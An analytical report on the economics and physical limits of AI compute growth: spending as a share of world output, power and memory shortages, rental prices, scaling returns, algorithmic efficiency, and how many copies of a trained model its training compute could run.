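In practice the ceiling is well below 100%. Meta is unlikely to give up the chips it uses to choose advertisements, and cloud companies have promised much of their capacity to other customers under long contracts. A developer can buy out those customers, but probably at a high price. Anthropic's deal for the Colossus 1 data centre moved chips from one leading developer to another, so it did not increase the group's combined share.

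Once developers' share of the industry's compute stops rising, their compute can grow 4x a year only if the whole industry's does too. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, the world's spending on AI would then have to grow 2.7x a year instead of 1.7x.

### When would AI take a tenth of world output?

You expected AI capital expenditure to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026, which is almost 1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) and 3% of US GDP. If it is $1 trillion in 2027 and gross world product is $120 trillion, AI would take 0.83% of world output. The $120 trillion figure is consistent with SIPRI's estimate of military spending, which implies a gross world product of about $115 trillion for 2025.

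Ten per cent is a reasonable point at which to ask whether spending could keep growing so fast. It has no special economic meaning, but it is four times the share that the world spends on its armed forces. To get there, AI's share of output has to grow twelvefold:

years to reach 10% = ln 12 ÷ ln(growth in spending ÷ growth in output)

The table gives the number of years after 2027. World output stays at $120 trillion in one column and grows 5% a year, including inflation, in the other.

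| Growth in spending | Growth in compute bought | Output stays flat | Output grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46x a year (analysts' consensus for 2027) | 2.2x | 6.6 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.7x a year (recent trend) | 2.5x | 4.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 2.7x a year | 4x, if chips improve 1.49x | 2.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 3.1x a year | 4x, if chips improve 1.3x | 2.2 years | 2.3 years |

If the recent trend continues, AI spending would reach a tenth of world output in late 2031 or early 2032. If spending grows fast enough to sustain 4x growth in compute, it would reach that share in 2029.

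The growth rate of AI spending, which depends on chips, affects when spending reaches its limit far more than the starting point or the limit itself. If spending grows 1.7x a year, starting from Morgan Stanley's broader count of $1.66 trillion in 2027 brings the date forward by only about a year. If the world would accept spending 20% of its output on AI instead of 10%, the date moves back by about a year and a half at 1.7x growth and eight months at 3.1x.

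Epoch AI gives the 1.49x figure for chips a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x, and improvement has been very uneven from year to year. Performance per dollar improved only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If improvement slowed to 6% a year again, 4x annual growth in compute would require spending to grow 3.8x a year, and at that rate AI spending would reach a tenth of world output by the end of 2028.

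Slower spending growth also buys more compute by the time spending reaches the same ceiling, because chips have longer to improve. If economic output stays flat and AI spending grows 2.7x a year, spending reaches 10% of output in mid-2029 and buys about 33 times as much compute that year as in 2027. At 1.7x a year, it reaches 10% in late 2031 and buys about 78 times as much as in 2027.

Compute would keep growing after spending reached the ceiling, but more slowly. If spending grew only as fast as the economy, at 5% a year, and chips still improved 1.49x a year, the amount of compute bought would rise about 1.56x a year.

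### Could AI pay for its own growth?

These dates don't account for anything AI might add to the world economy. If AI did a large part of the world's work, output might grow much faster, and the same share of it would pay for far more chips.

Epoch AI built an economic model of this possibility and described it in *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It works as a loop:

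1. The economy invests in chips, data centres and chip factories, and in research that improves hardware and software. Together these produce "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Some of the effective compute goes to training, which widens the range of tasks that AI can do. The rest goes to inference, which in effect supplies more digital workers for those tasks.
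3. AI, people and other capital produce the world's output.
4. Part of that output pays for the next round of investment.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximize the present value of everything people will ever consume. The planner cannot expand instantly, because faster construction is more expensive in the model. Tasks that AI can't yet do also limit the value of those it can. If AI designs a house in a minute but people still have to build it, houses don't become much more plentiful.

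*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, because automation would be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If fully automating their work were worth that much a year, achieving it one year sooner would be worth $50 trillion, which could justify spending even $25 trillion.

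The model also produces very rapid growth well before AI can do all economically useful tasks. With its standard settings, the world economy grows more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of these tasks, and more than 30% a year once AI can do 50% to 70% of them.

In GATE's standard run, the world economy grows 23% in 2027. Even if it continued at that rate, it would not keep up with the spending needed for 4x annual growth in compute. That spending would rise 3.1x a year and reach a tenth of output in 2.7 years instead of 2.3, a delay of about five months. If spending followed the recent trend of 1.7x a year, it would take 7.7 years instead of 5.2.

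GATE is better evidence that 10% is the wrong ceiling. If the world would gain from putting 24% of its output into AI, spending could keep growing 1.7x a year for almost two years longer. But 24% is the share that would be best for the world as a whole, and nobody controls the whole world's investment. Each company compares its costs with its own revenue and ignores benefits that go to its customers or to rivals who copy its research.

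Potlogea and Ho tried to allow for this. When they assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research, the first year's investment barely changed. They then added the assumption that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. That brought investment down to about 15% of output, which is still more than 30 times what the hyperscalers spent in 2025. They offer several possible explanations for the gap, including fear of future regulation or taxes, but say they can't identify the main one.

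The model may also be wrong in ways investors can see, as *GATE* acknowledges. It leaves out shortages of training data and treats tasks that need a robot much like tasks that need only a computer. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper, called some of its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. Those costs determine how much a planner can usefully spend in one year, so the $25 trillion figure depends heavily on them.

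Other critics think GATE is too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that its assumptions amount to ignoring superhuman AI, which might greatly speed up research or the building of chip factories. Potlogea and Ho call 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely", and Epoch AI warns that the model's results depend on its assumptions and are not forecasts. The 23% figure also depends on investment in 2025 that nobody made, so it is a poor guide to actual growth in 2027.

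If AI spending reached a tenth of the $120 trillion world economy, it would be $12 trillion a year, or about 24% of what the world's workers earn. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $105 billion a year, or 0.2% of what workers earn. To pay for $12 trillion of spending from revenue, the industry would need roughly 114 times as much as those two companies took in.

If AI developers' revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach $12 trillion around the end of 2030, slightly before spending would on its 1.7x trend. So AI could conceivably fund its own growth. But within about four years it would have to be worth a quarter of the world's wage bill to its customers, and developers would have to collect that value despite competition. If revenue only doubled each year, it would be less than $2.5 trillion by then.

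### Would more money buy more compute?

All of this assumes that a larger budget buys more chips. In 2024 Epoch AI examined four possible physical limits, leaving aside cost, to see whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year through 2030.

| Limit | What a developer might have by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
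| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | (no quantity) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency means unavoidable delay. A model processes its training text in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one, so one batch has to finish before the next can start. More chips can handle larger batches, but beyond a certain point, increasing the batch size adds little to what the model learns. A large enough run therefore can't be finished in time, however many chips it uses.

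The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Berg and Ho later thought a US national project could reach that size by the end of 2027. The study projected that power would run short first, followed by chips.

Its power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts of capacity. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. But by 2030, chips would do four times as much work per watt, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or around 6 gigawatts.

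The study's estimate for chips still looks attainable two years later. Chipmakers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5x a year, it will reach about 780 million by the end of 2029, ignoring chips that wear out. In the study's central case, one training run would use 100 million, or about an eighth of them.

But its central projection for power, about 30 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity in the United States by 2030, looks too low. OpenAI's fleet uses about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that ratio all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 22 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The US share would then be around 16 gigawatts, more than half the 2030 projection with four years left.

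By late 2025, memory was perhaps the tightest limit, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory beside it, which holds the model and feeds data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry.

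Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Both shares could be off by around ten points if every component's price were at the edge of its likely range. Chip designers spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, $30 billion more than in 2024, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

AI companies can spend their way out of a shortage more easily when other industries use much of the scarce part. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's most advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Phones and other products also use advanced dies, so AI companies could get many more by outbidding the makers of those products. But the same four designers already used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced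 packaging that joins memory and processor, so outbidding other buyers could get them little more.

The supply of those parts can grow only through new or converted production lines, and it is growing. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers (discs of silicon that each carry many chips) a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later, and 70,000 at the end of 2025, taking the midpoint of each estimate. The research firm TrendForce says memory makers are also switching from ordinary memory to the kind that AI needs, but it still expects supplies to be tight through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

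A single buyer can grow faster than the industry as a whole. Broadcom doubled the computing power of the Google TPUs it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025. Part of the increase came from a more powerful chip design, but Broadcom also shipped about 65% more chips. If it got the memory for them by outbidding Nvidia or AMD, the worldwide total rose by less than Broadcom's shipments did.

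Power becomes a much harder problem as spending grows. The price and energy use of chips per operation have fallen at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips still needs about as much electricity as before. If spending rises twelvefold, the power needed for new chips also rises about twelvefold.

At today's $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion pays for about 26 gigawatts of new data centres. Spending $12 trillion, a tenth of world output, would pay for about 316 gigawatts in a single year. By comparison, US power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023. Even half of GATE's $25 trillion would have required slightly more than 316 gigawatts in 2025, which nobody could have supplied at such short notice, however much they spent.

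A buyer with enough money can get power stations by ordering them early enough. The 2024 study projected that by 2030 the equipment to power a large run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, which anyone who can pay for the chips could afford. It estimated that a rapid expansion of gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to build. If the 1.7x trend continued, somebody would have to commit to the power supply for 2031 between 2026 and 2028, well before anyone knew whether the revenue would arrive.

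### When a shortage looks like a high cost

Suppose buyers rented 100 units of computing time last year at $1 each. This year they want four times as much and have budgeted $400, but suppliers can provide only 250 units. If suppliers sell all 250 to the highest bidders, the price rises to $1.60, and buyers pay four times as much as last year for two and a half times the computing time. If buyers double their budgets to $800, the price rises to $3.20 and they still get only 250 units.

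Every buyer in this example would say that computing had become too expensive, and a small developer that couldn't pay $3.20 would correctly say that it had run out of money. With more money, that developer could have bought computing, but another developer would have got less. The extra $400 goes as profit to whoever owns the chips or makes the scarce parts.

Between January and October 2026, rents rose 160% for Nvidia's H200 chips, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. At October prices, a dollar spent renting H200s bought 38% as much computing as in January. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so its larger price rise is consistent with a memory shortage.

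These figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that benefits when people believe demand for AI is strong, which took them from a data provider. They cover new rentals, while large developers rent most of their chips under long contracts at older prices. The increase is still too large to ignore. The estimate that chips improve 1.49x a year doesn't reflect it, because that estimate stops at the end of 2025 and uses purchase prices. If rents stay high until current contracts expire, compute will grow more slowly for the same spending than the calculations above assume.

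Microsoft is the clearest case of a company that couldn't spend its money on time. It planned $50 billion of capital expenditure for the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late, according to The Standard's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Its free cash flow was $18.6 billion, about $10 billion more than analysts had expected, and revenue from its cloud business Azure grew 48%. It then cut its forecast for all of 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion and said spending would speed up in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*.

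The lower forecast was Microsoft's second cut of the year, and investors could easily have read it as a loss of confidence. The first cut, from $190 billion to $175 billion in July, came from an accounting change that spread the cost of data-centre leases over 25 years instead of 15, according to Dunya News' *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise*. Microsoft said its actual plans had not changed.

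Conversely, a lack of money can look like a late delivery. Microsoft was waiting for capacity from companies that rent out GPUs, and its suppliers include neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius. *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (udn) reported that investors were already worried that autumn about how these companies would go on borrowing. None of the reports says that a shortage of credit caused the delays, and a lack of electricity and local opposition have held up other AI data centres, but Microsoft's accounts would look the same whether or not credit was the cause.

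A slowdown may be unrelated to money or supply, so it is not in itself evidence of a cost limit. In 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training to deal with safety and security problems.

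## If spending slows, how much does capability slow?

If AI spending stopped growing, capability would probably keep improving at 30% to 70% of its recent pace. A dollar would still buy more computing each year, and developers would still find ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. The range is wide mainly because researchers disagree about whether training methods would keep improving without growing budgets for experiments.

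### What ten times the compute buys

Developers track how well a language model has learned with a number called loss, which falls as the model predicts text more accurately. Some loss is unavoidable, since nobody could predict exactly what a person will write next. Scaling laws describe how the rest falls as compute grows:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. For example, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the floor at 1.9 and fits a curve of this kind to the loss above it.

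If b is 0.15, ten times the compute cuts the loss above the floor by 29%, because 10^(−0.15) is about 0.71. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 29%, so halving the loss above the floor takes about 100 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 100.

A 29% cut in error from ten times the compute can matter a lot on long tasks. If any mistake ruins the result, a model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps would finish a 300-step task 5% of the time. With 29% fewer mistakes, it would finish 12% of the time. Real models can often correct themselves, and text prediction errors don't translate this neatly into mistakes on tasks, but small improvements do compound over many steps.

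METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes from two open model families and estimated that the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.454. By that estimate, ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks about 2.8 times as long.

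Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, also show substantial gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Its central estimate implies that ten times the training compute adds 0.39, more than a third of the gap between those two models. Steady progress can look like a sudden leap on any one benchmark, because scores barely move while the questions are far too hard for the models, then climb quickly once models can answer some of them.

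### Are the returns too poor to pay for?

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) sets out the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that scaling is an extraordinarily expensive way to improve AI. In OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord thinks better algorithms don't change this pattern. If they cut the compute needed for every model to a third, the next generation would still need about 70 times as much as the last.

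Part of the loss can't be removed, so halving the total removes more than half of the part that can. If the irreducible part were also 1.9 in OpenAI's study, a fall from 6 to 3 would remove 73% of the reducible part. A millionfold increase in compute is still a lot for that improvement.

Ord's later work is about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Developers use it to teach models to reason. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated its returns from charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model:

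1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised o1's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%.
2. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.
3. Each early GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Earlier research suggests that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer.
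4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as computing longer per answer, so a jump of that size would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Developers got the early gains from reinforcement learning with very little extra compute because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch chart in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase from that point would take about five years of the world's electricity production.

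Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these estimates rest on very little data. OpenAI left the compute figures off its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. In one study at a much smaller scale, a different training algorithm more than doubled the slope. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. The factor of 10,000 may therefore describe OpenAI's first reasoning models better than later ones. Epoch AI does agree with Ord that much of the gain comes from models working longer on each answer, which costs money with every use.

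Ord also concedes that financial returns may grow much faster than technical scores. A model that reliably completes a job may be worth far more than one that almost completes it. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, so poor returns on technical measures have not yet meant poor returns in sales.

### What keeps growing on a flat budget

Suppose a developer owns its chips and has been expanding its compute 4x a year. It then freezes its yearly chip spending, while the computing power each dollar buys keeps growing 1.49x a year.

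| Year | Growth in compute bought that year | Growth in total compute owned |
|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | 4x | 4x |
| First year after | 1.49x | 2.1x |
| Second | 1.49x | 1.8x |
| Third | 1.49x | 1.7x |
| Fourth | 1.49x | 1.6x |

The total more than doubles in the first year because three-quarters of the existing chips came from the previous year's budget, and the same budget now buys more. Growth then slows towards 1.49x a year. Chips wearing out would slow it further.

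A developer that rents its chips doesn't have this cushion. On a flat rental budget, its compute would grow 1.49x a year only if rental prices fell as fast as the cost of computing hardware, but rental prices rose in 2026.

Algorithmic efficiency also keeps rising. If it triples each year while compute grows 1.49x, effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows about 4.5x a year.

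Ho and colleagues estimate that the most capable models have gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale. If training compute had stayed fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 points a year, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, more than half of the progress didn't depend on larger training runs.

### How fast does efficiency improve?

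Published estimates run from about 3x a year to 60x, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | What had to stay the same | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | Performance from pre-training alone, 2012–2023 | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | Time horizon | 1.9x to 37x |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | Capability across many benchmarks, without distilled models | 1x to 50x |
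| MIRI | 16x to 60x | Average score on ten benchmarks, for the cheapest model to reach it, 2023–2025 | 2x to 200x around a best guess of 20x |

The 3x estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and leaves out post-training, which is everything developers do after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. The 6x estimate captures some of the gains from post-training because it uses benchmarks, which test finished models.

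To get 6x, Ho and colleagues estimated how much of each model's improvement came from compute. They compared smaller and larger models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the training method stayed the same. In the third generation, extra compute appeared to help less, so better methods had to explain more of the progress. That generation alone gives about 20x a year, while the other two give 4x and 5x.

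MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each benchmark score and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across score levels was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x.

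This method counts models that learned from the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation. The smaller model's total leaves out the compute used to train the larger one, so the apparent reduction in compute can be very large. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

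The gains also vary widely by score level, from about 2x to 30,000x a year in the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. A critic suspected that the high figures came from two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Removing both lowered the weighted average to 44x but left the median at 16x. Later models may also score higher because developers have tuned them for the benchmarks. Still, the same critic predicted a fall of about 13x over the following year for one score level, so the two sides disagreed less than their argument suggests.

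For a frontier developer on a flat budget, 3x to 6x is the more relevant range, because such a developer can't distil a more capable model until someone has trained one.

### Would efficiency slow down too?

The calculation so far assumes that methods improve every year regardless of spending. But developers find better methods by running experiments, which need a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. A spending freeze would limit experiments as well as final training runs.

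Larger training runs may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and found that the improvements together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Earlier work had estimated a total gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. To see where the rest came from, they compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM design at different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower level that is harder to reach.

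Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs, so a developer that stopped increasing compute would stop getting those extra gains. If that pattern holds for much larger models, the transformer, invented in 2017, kept producing apparent progress for years simply because developers used it with more compute.

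The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to frontier models requires a very long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested whether newer methods benefit more from scale and found a negligible effect. Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the improvement, and notes that capability rose over a recent year without much growth in training compute. That supports the view that progress can continue without larger training runs. It doesn't show what would happen in a full spending freeze, because developers' total compute, including what they use for experiments, was still growing rapidly.

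How much this matters depends on whether efficiency gains continue at their old rate or slow in proportion to compute. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so for a developer whose compute growth falls from 4x to 1.49x a year:

new pace ÷ old pace = ln(growth in effective compute after) ÷ ln(growth before)

| What happens to efficiency | Growth in effective compute before | Growth after | New pace of capability |
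|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising 6x a year | 24x | 8.9x | 69% |
| Keeps rising 3x a year | 12x | 4.5x | 60% |
| Slows from 3x to 1.4x a year, in proportion to compute | 12x | 2.0x | 29% |

Progress that used to take one year would take 1.5 to 3.5 years. I think the lower end is more likely during a long freeze, because experiments use so much compute.

AI could weaken this link by doing more of the research itself. More capable models might design better experiments, waste fewer of them and write code faster, so that efficiency kept rising on the same budget. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to accelerate without more staff or compute, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index, a rescaled version of the scale Ho's team built, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding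 agents appeared. They think the effect has been growing, but describe their data and model as highly uncertain. AI systems doing research also need compute, so replacing people with them doesn't remove the limit on experiments.

### How long would a slowdown delay AI?

Whitfill and colleagues turn the link between compute and efficiency into a forecast. Their model works like this:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute.
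2. Efficiency improves when developers spend compute on experiments, though new ideas may get harder to find.
3. If compute for experiments grows steadily, efficiency settles into steady growth too, at a rate proportional to the growth of that compute.
4. Training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, so the time horizon grows in proportion to it:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

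The constant c comes from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Efficiency responds to a change in compute growth within months, so past progress would do little to delay the slowdown.

The team then applied OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which the company's compute grows more slowly from about 2028. The table compares the resulting dates with those expected if the past trend continued.

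| What AI can do | How compute affects the time horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, half the time | Same returns at every scale | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, half the time | Same returns at every scale | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks, 80% of the time | Same returns at every scale | 7 years |
| Week-long tasks, half the time | Returns diminish as compute grows | 7 years |

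Harder tasks face longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. Suppose a model can complete 8-hour tasks and its time horizon doubles every 7 months. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 4.4 doublings, or 2.6 years. If each doubling took 14 months, it would take 5.1 years. Requiring 80% reliability adds more doublings, because models can complete only shorter tasks that reliably.

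The last row matters because the evidence for steady returns is thin. In the two model families the team tested, the time horizon rose slightly more slowly at the largest scales. This was partly due to how the developers trained the larger models, and correcting for that brought the relationship closer to a straight line. When the team allowed for the remaining curve, the delay for week-long tasks grew from 2 years to 7.

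The model also assumes that only compute limits research, which rules out a rapid acceleration from AI doing the research. If the model included human researchers as well, and their numbers kept growing, halving the growth rate of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

A larger problem is that progress has not been perfectly steady. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of capability growth nearly doubled around April 2024, although their method often finds accelerations that aren't there. They attribute at least some of the faster progress to reasoning models. A similar advance after 2028 could shorten the delays by years, and an unusually slow period could lengthen them. The forecast also depends on OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, which may change.

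Even so, the delayed dates are more plausible than those projected from the trend, because continuing it would soon require spending a large share of the world's output on AI.

### The cost of being first

The Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to show that large budgets were unnecessary. It reported a low training cost and appeared to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months, using less training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model of September 2025. That much compute would cost about $3 million on H100s running at a third of their rated 8-bit speed, at the $1.95 per GPU-hour that Anthropic paid in 2024.

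That figure leaves out staff, experiments and failed runs. DeepSeek also avoided some of the cost of discovery because OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked. A developer that knows a result is possible can skip many of the approaches the first developer had to try. Epoch AI says DeepSeek's quick catch-up is less puzzling if efficiency improves several times a year, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation.

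The next table shows how quickly the cost of matching a model could fall. It starts with a $1.5 billion training run, Matsuoka's estimate for the 2026 frontier, and assumes computing power per dollar also improves 1.49x a year.

| Efficiency gain for a follower | Cost of matching it after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | $340 million | $75 million |
| 6x a year | $170 million | $19 million |
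| 20x a year, MIRI's best guess for catching up | $50 million | $1.7 million |

The bottom row probably understates the cost of catching up. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, and Epoch AI finds that heavily distilled ones seem more brittle. A follower that matches a leader's benchmark score may therefore still have a worse product.

A company that spends $1.5 billion on a new model has to earn most of it back before rivals imitate the model and offer something similar for a fraction of the price. If rivals catch up faster, being first becomes less profitable, and spending at the frontier could slow even when lenders have plenty of money. Anthropic tries to stop customers from training rival models on Claude's output partly to guard against such imitation.

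However, followers depend on leaders to keep spending. If leaders froze their budgets, followers would close most of the gap and then have to pay for new advances themselves.

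## Can an expensive model be run in large numbers?

The chips that trained a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so even an extremely expensive model can be run in large numbers. The number of copies depends on how much of a chip each one needs, and agents on long tasks need far more than the figure used in the usual calculation.

### Why a model isn't like a bomber

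The US Air Force's B-2 stealth bomber was expensive to develop, and each aircraft was expensive to build. *B-2 Bomber* (1997), an audit by the US General Accounting Office, put the programme at $44.7 billion for 21 aircraft, or $2.13 billion each. The National Interest's *B-2* puts the average cost of building one aircraft at $737 million, or $929 million with spare parts, equipment and software.

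The original plan was for 132 aircraft, but the Air Force got 21. At $929 million each, those 21 account for $19.5 billion of the total, which leaves $25.2 billion for development. Spread over 132 aircraft, development would have added about $0.2 billion to the cost of each instead of $1.2 billion, and the average cost would have fallen to $1.1 billion. But the last aircraft would still have cost about $929 million, or somewhat less if the factory had become more efficient, and the total cost would have more than tripled. GAO also warned that the Air Force might need special shelters at its forward bases to protect the aircraft's radar-evading surfaces.

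A trained model is a file of numbers. Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters, takes up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in about seven minutes.

Chips have to run a model's file, so the real cost of another copy is the computing time it uses. The same chips can run different models, so a data centre can switch to a new one as soon as the file arrives. The Air Force, by contrast, couldn't turn its older bombers into B-2s.

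### Counting the copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a well-known version of this argument in 2022. He estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He assumed a training run far larger than any that has been done so far. Dario Amodei similarly wrote in 2024 that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it.

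The simplest calculation assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. With N parameters, D tokens of training text and the usual 6 FLOP for training and 2 for inference, the computation that trained the model could generate

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

A larger model needs more computation for each token it writes, but it also needed proportionally more for each token of training text, so the model's size doesn't change the ratio between the two.

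If D is 15 trillion, the training computation could generate 45 trillion tokens. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second without a break writes about 316 million a year, so 45 trillion tokens would keep about 143,000 copies running for a year. If training took only three months, the same cluster can do four times as much computation in a year and could run about 570,000 copies at once. In general,

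copies at once = 3D ÷ (tokens per second × seconds of training)

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this kind of reasoning to estimate that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4. He assumed 115 days of training and a model size that implies about 10 trillion tokens of text. Putting those numbers into the formula gives the same answer. He expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, because he assumed that each generation would have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data. In this calculation, only the extra data raises the count. If developers ran short of text and trained larger models on the same amount of data, training would cost more, but they could still run as many copies as before.

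The figure of 10 tokens a second is fairly arbitrary. It is about seven and a half words a second, which is faster than people speak. Someone who thinks 5 tokens a second is enough for one worker would count twice as many copies on the same chips.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it strange to assume that a developer would give its whole cluster over to running copies of a model when the goal is to have AI improve AI. Digital researchers would need chips for their experiments, just as human researchers do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at most about a third of its compute to serve users.

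AI 2027 projects that the leading company will have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, but will use only about 6% of them to run AI systems that do research. Another 35% goes to experiments and 20% to generating synthetic training data. The 6% is still enough to run about 1 million copies, each writing 500 words a second, which the forecast estimates is 50 times the speed of human thought.

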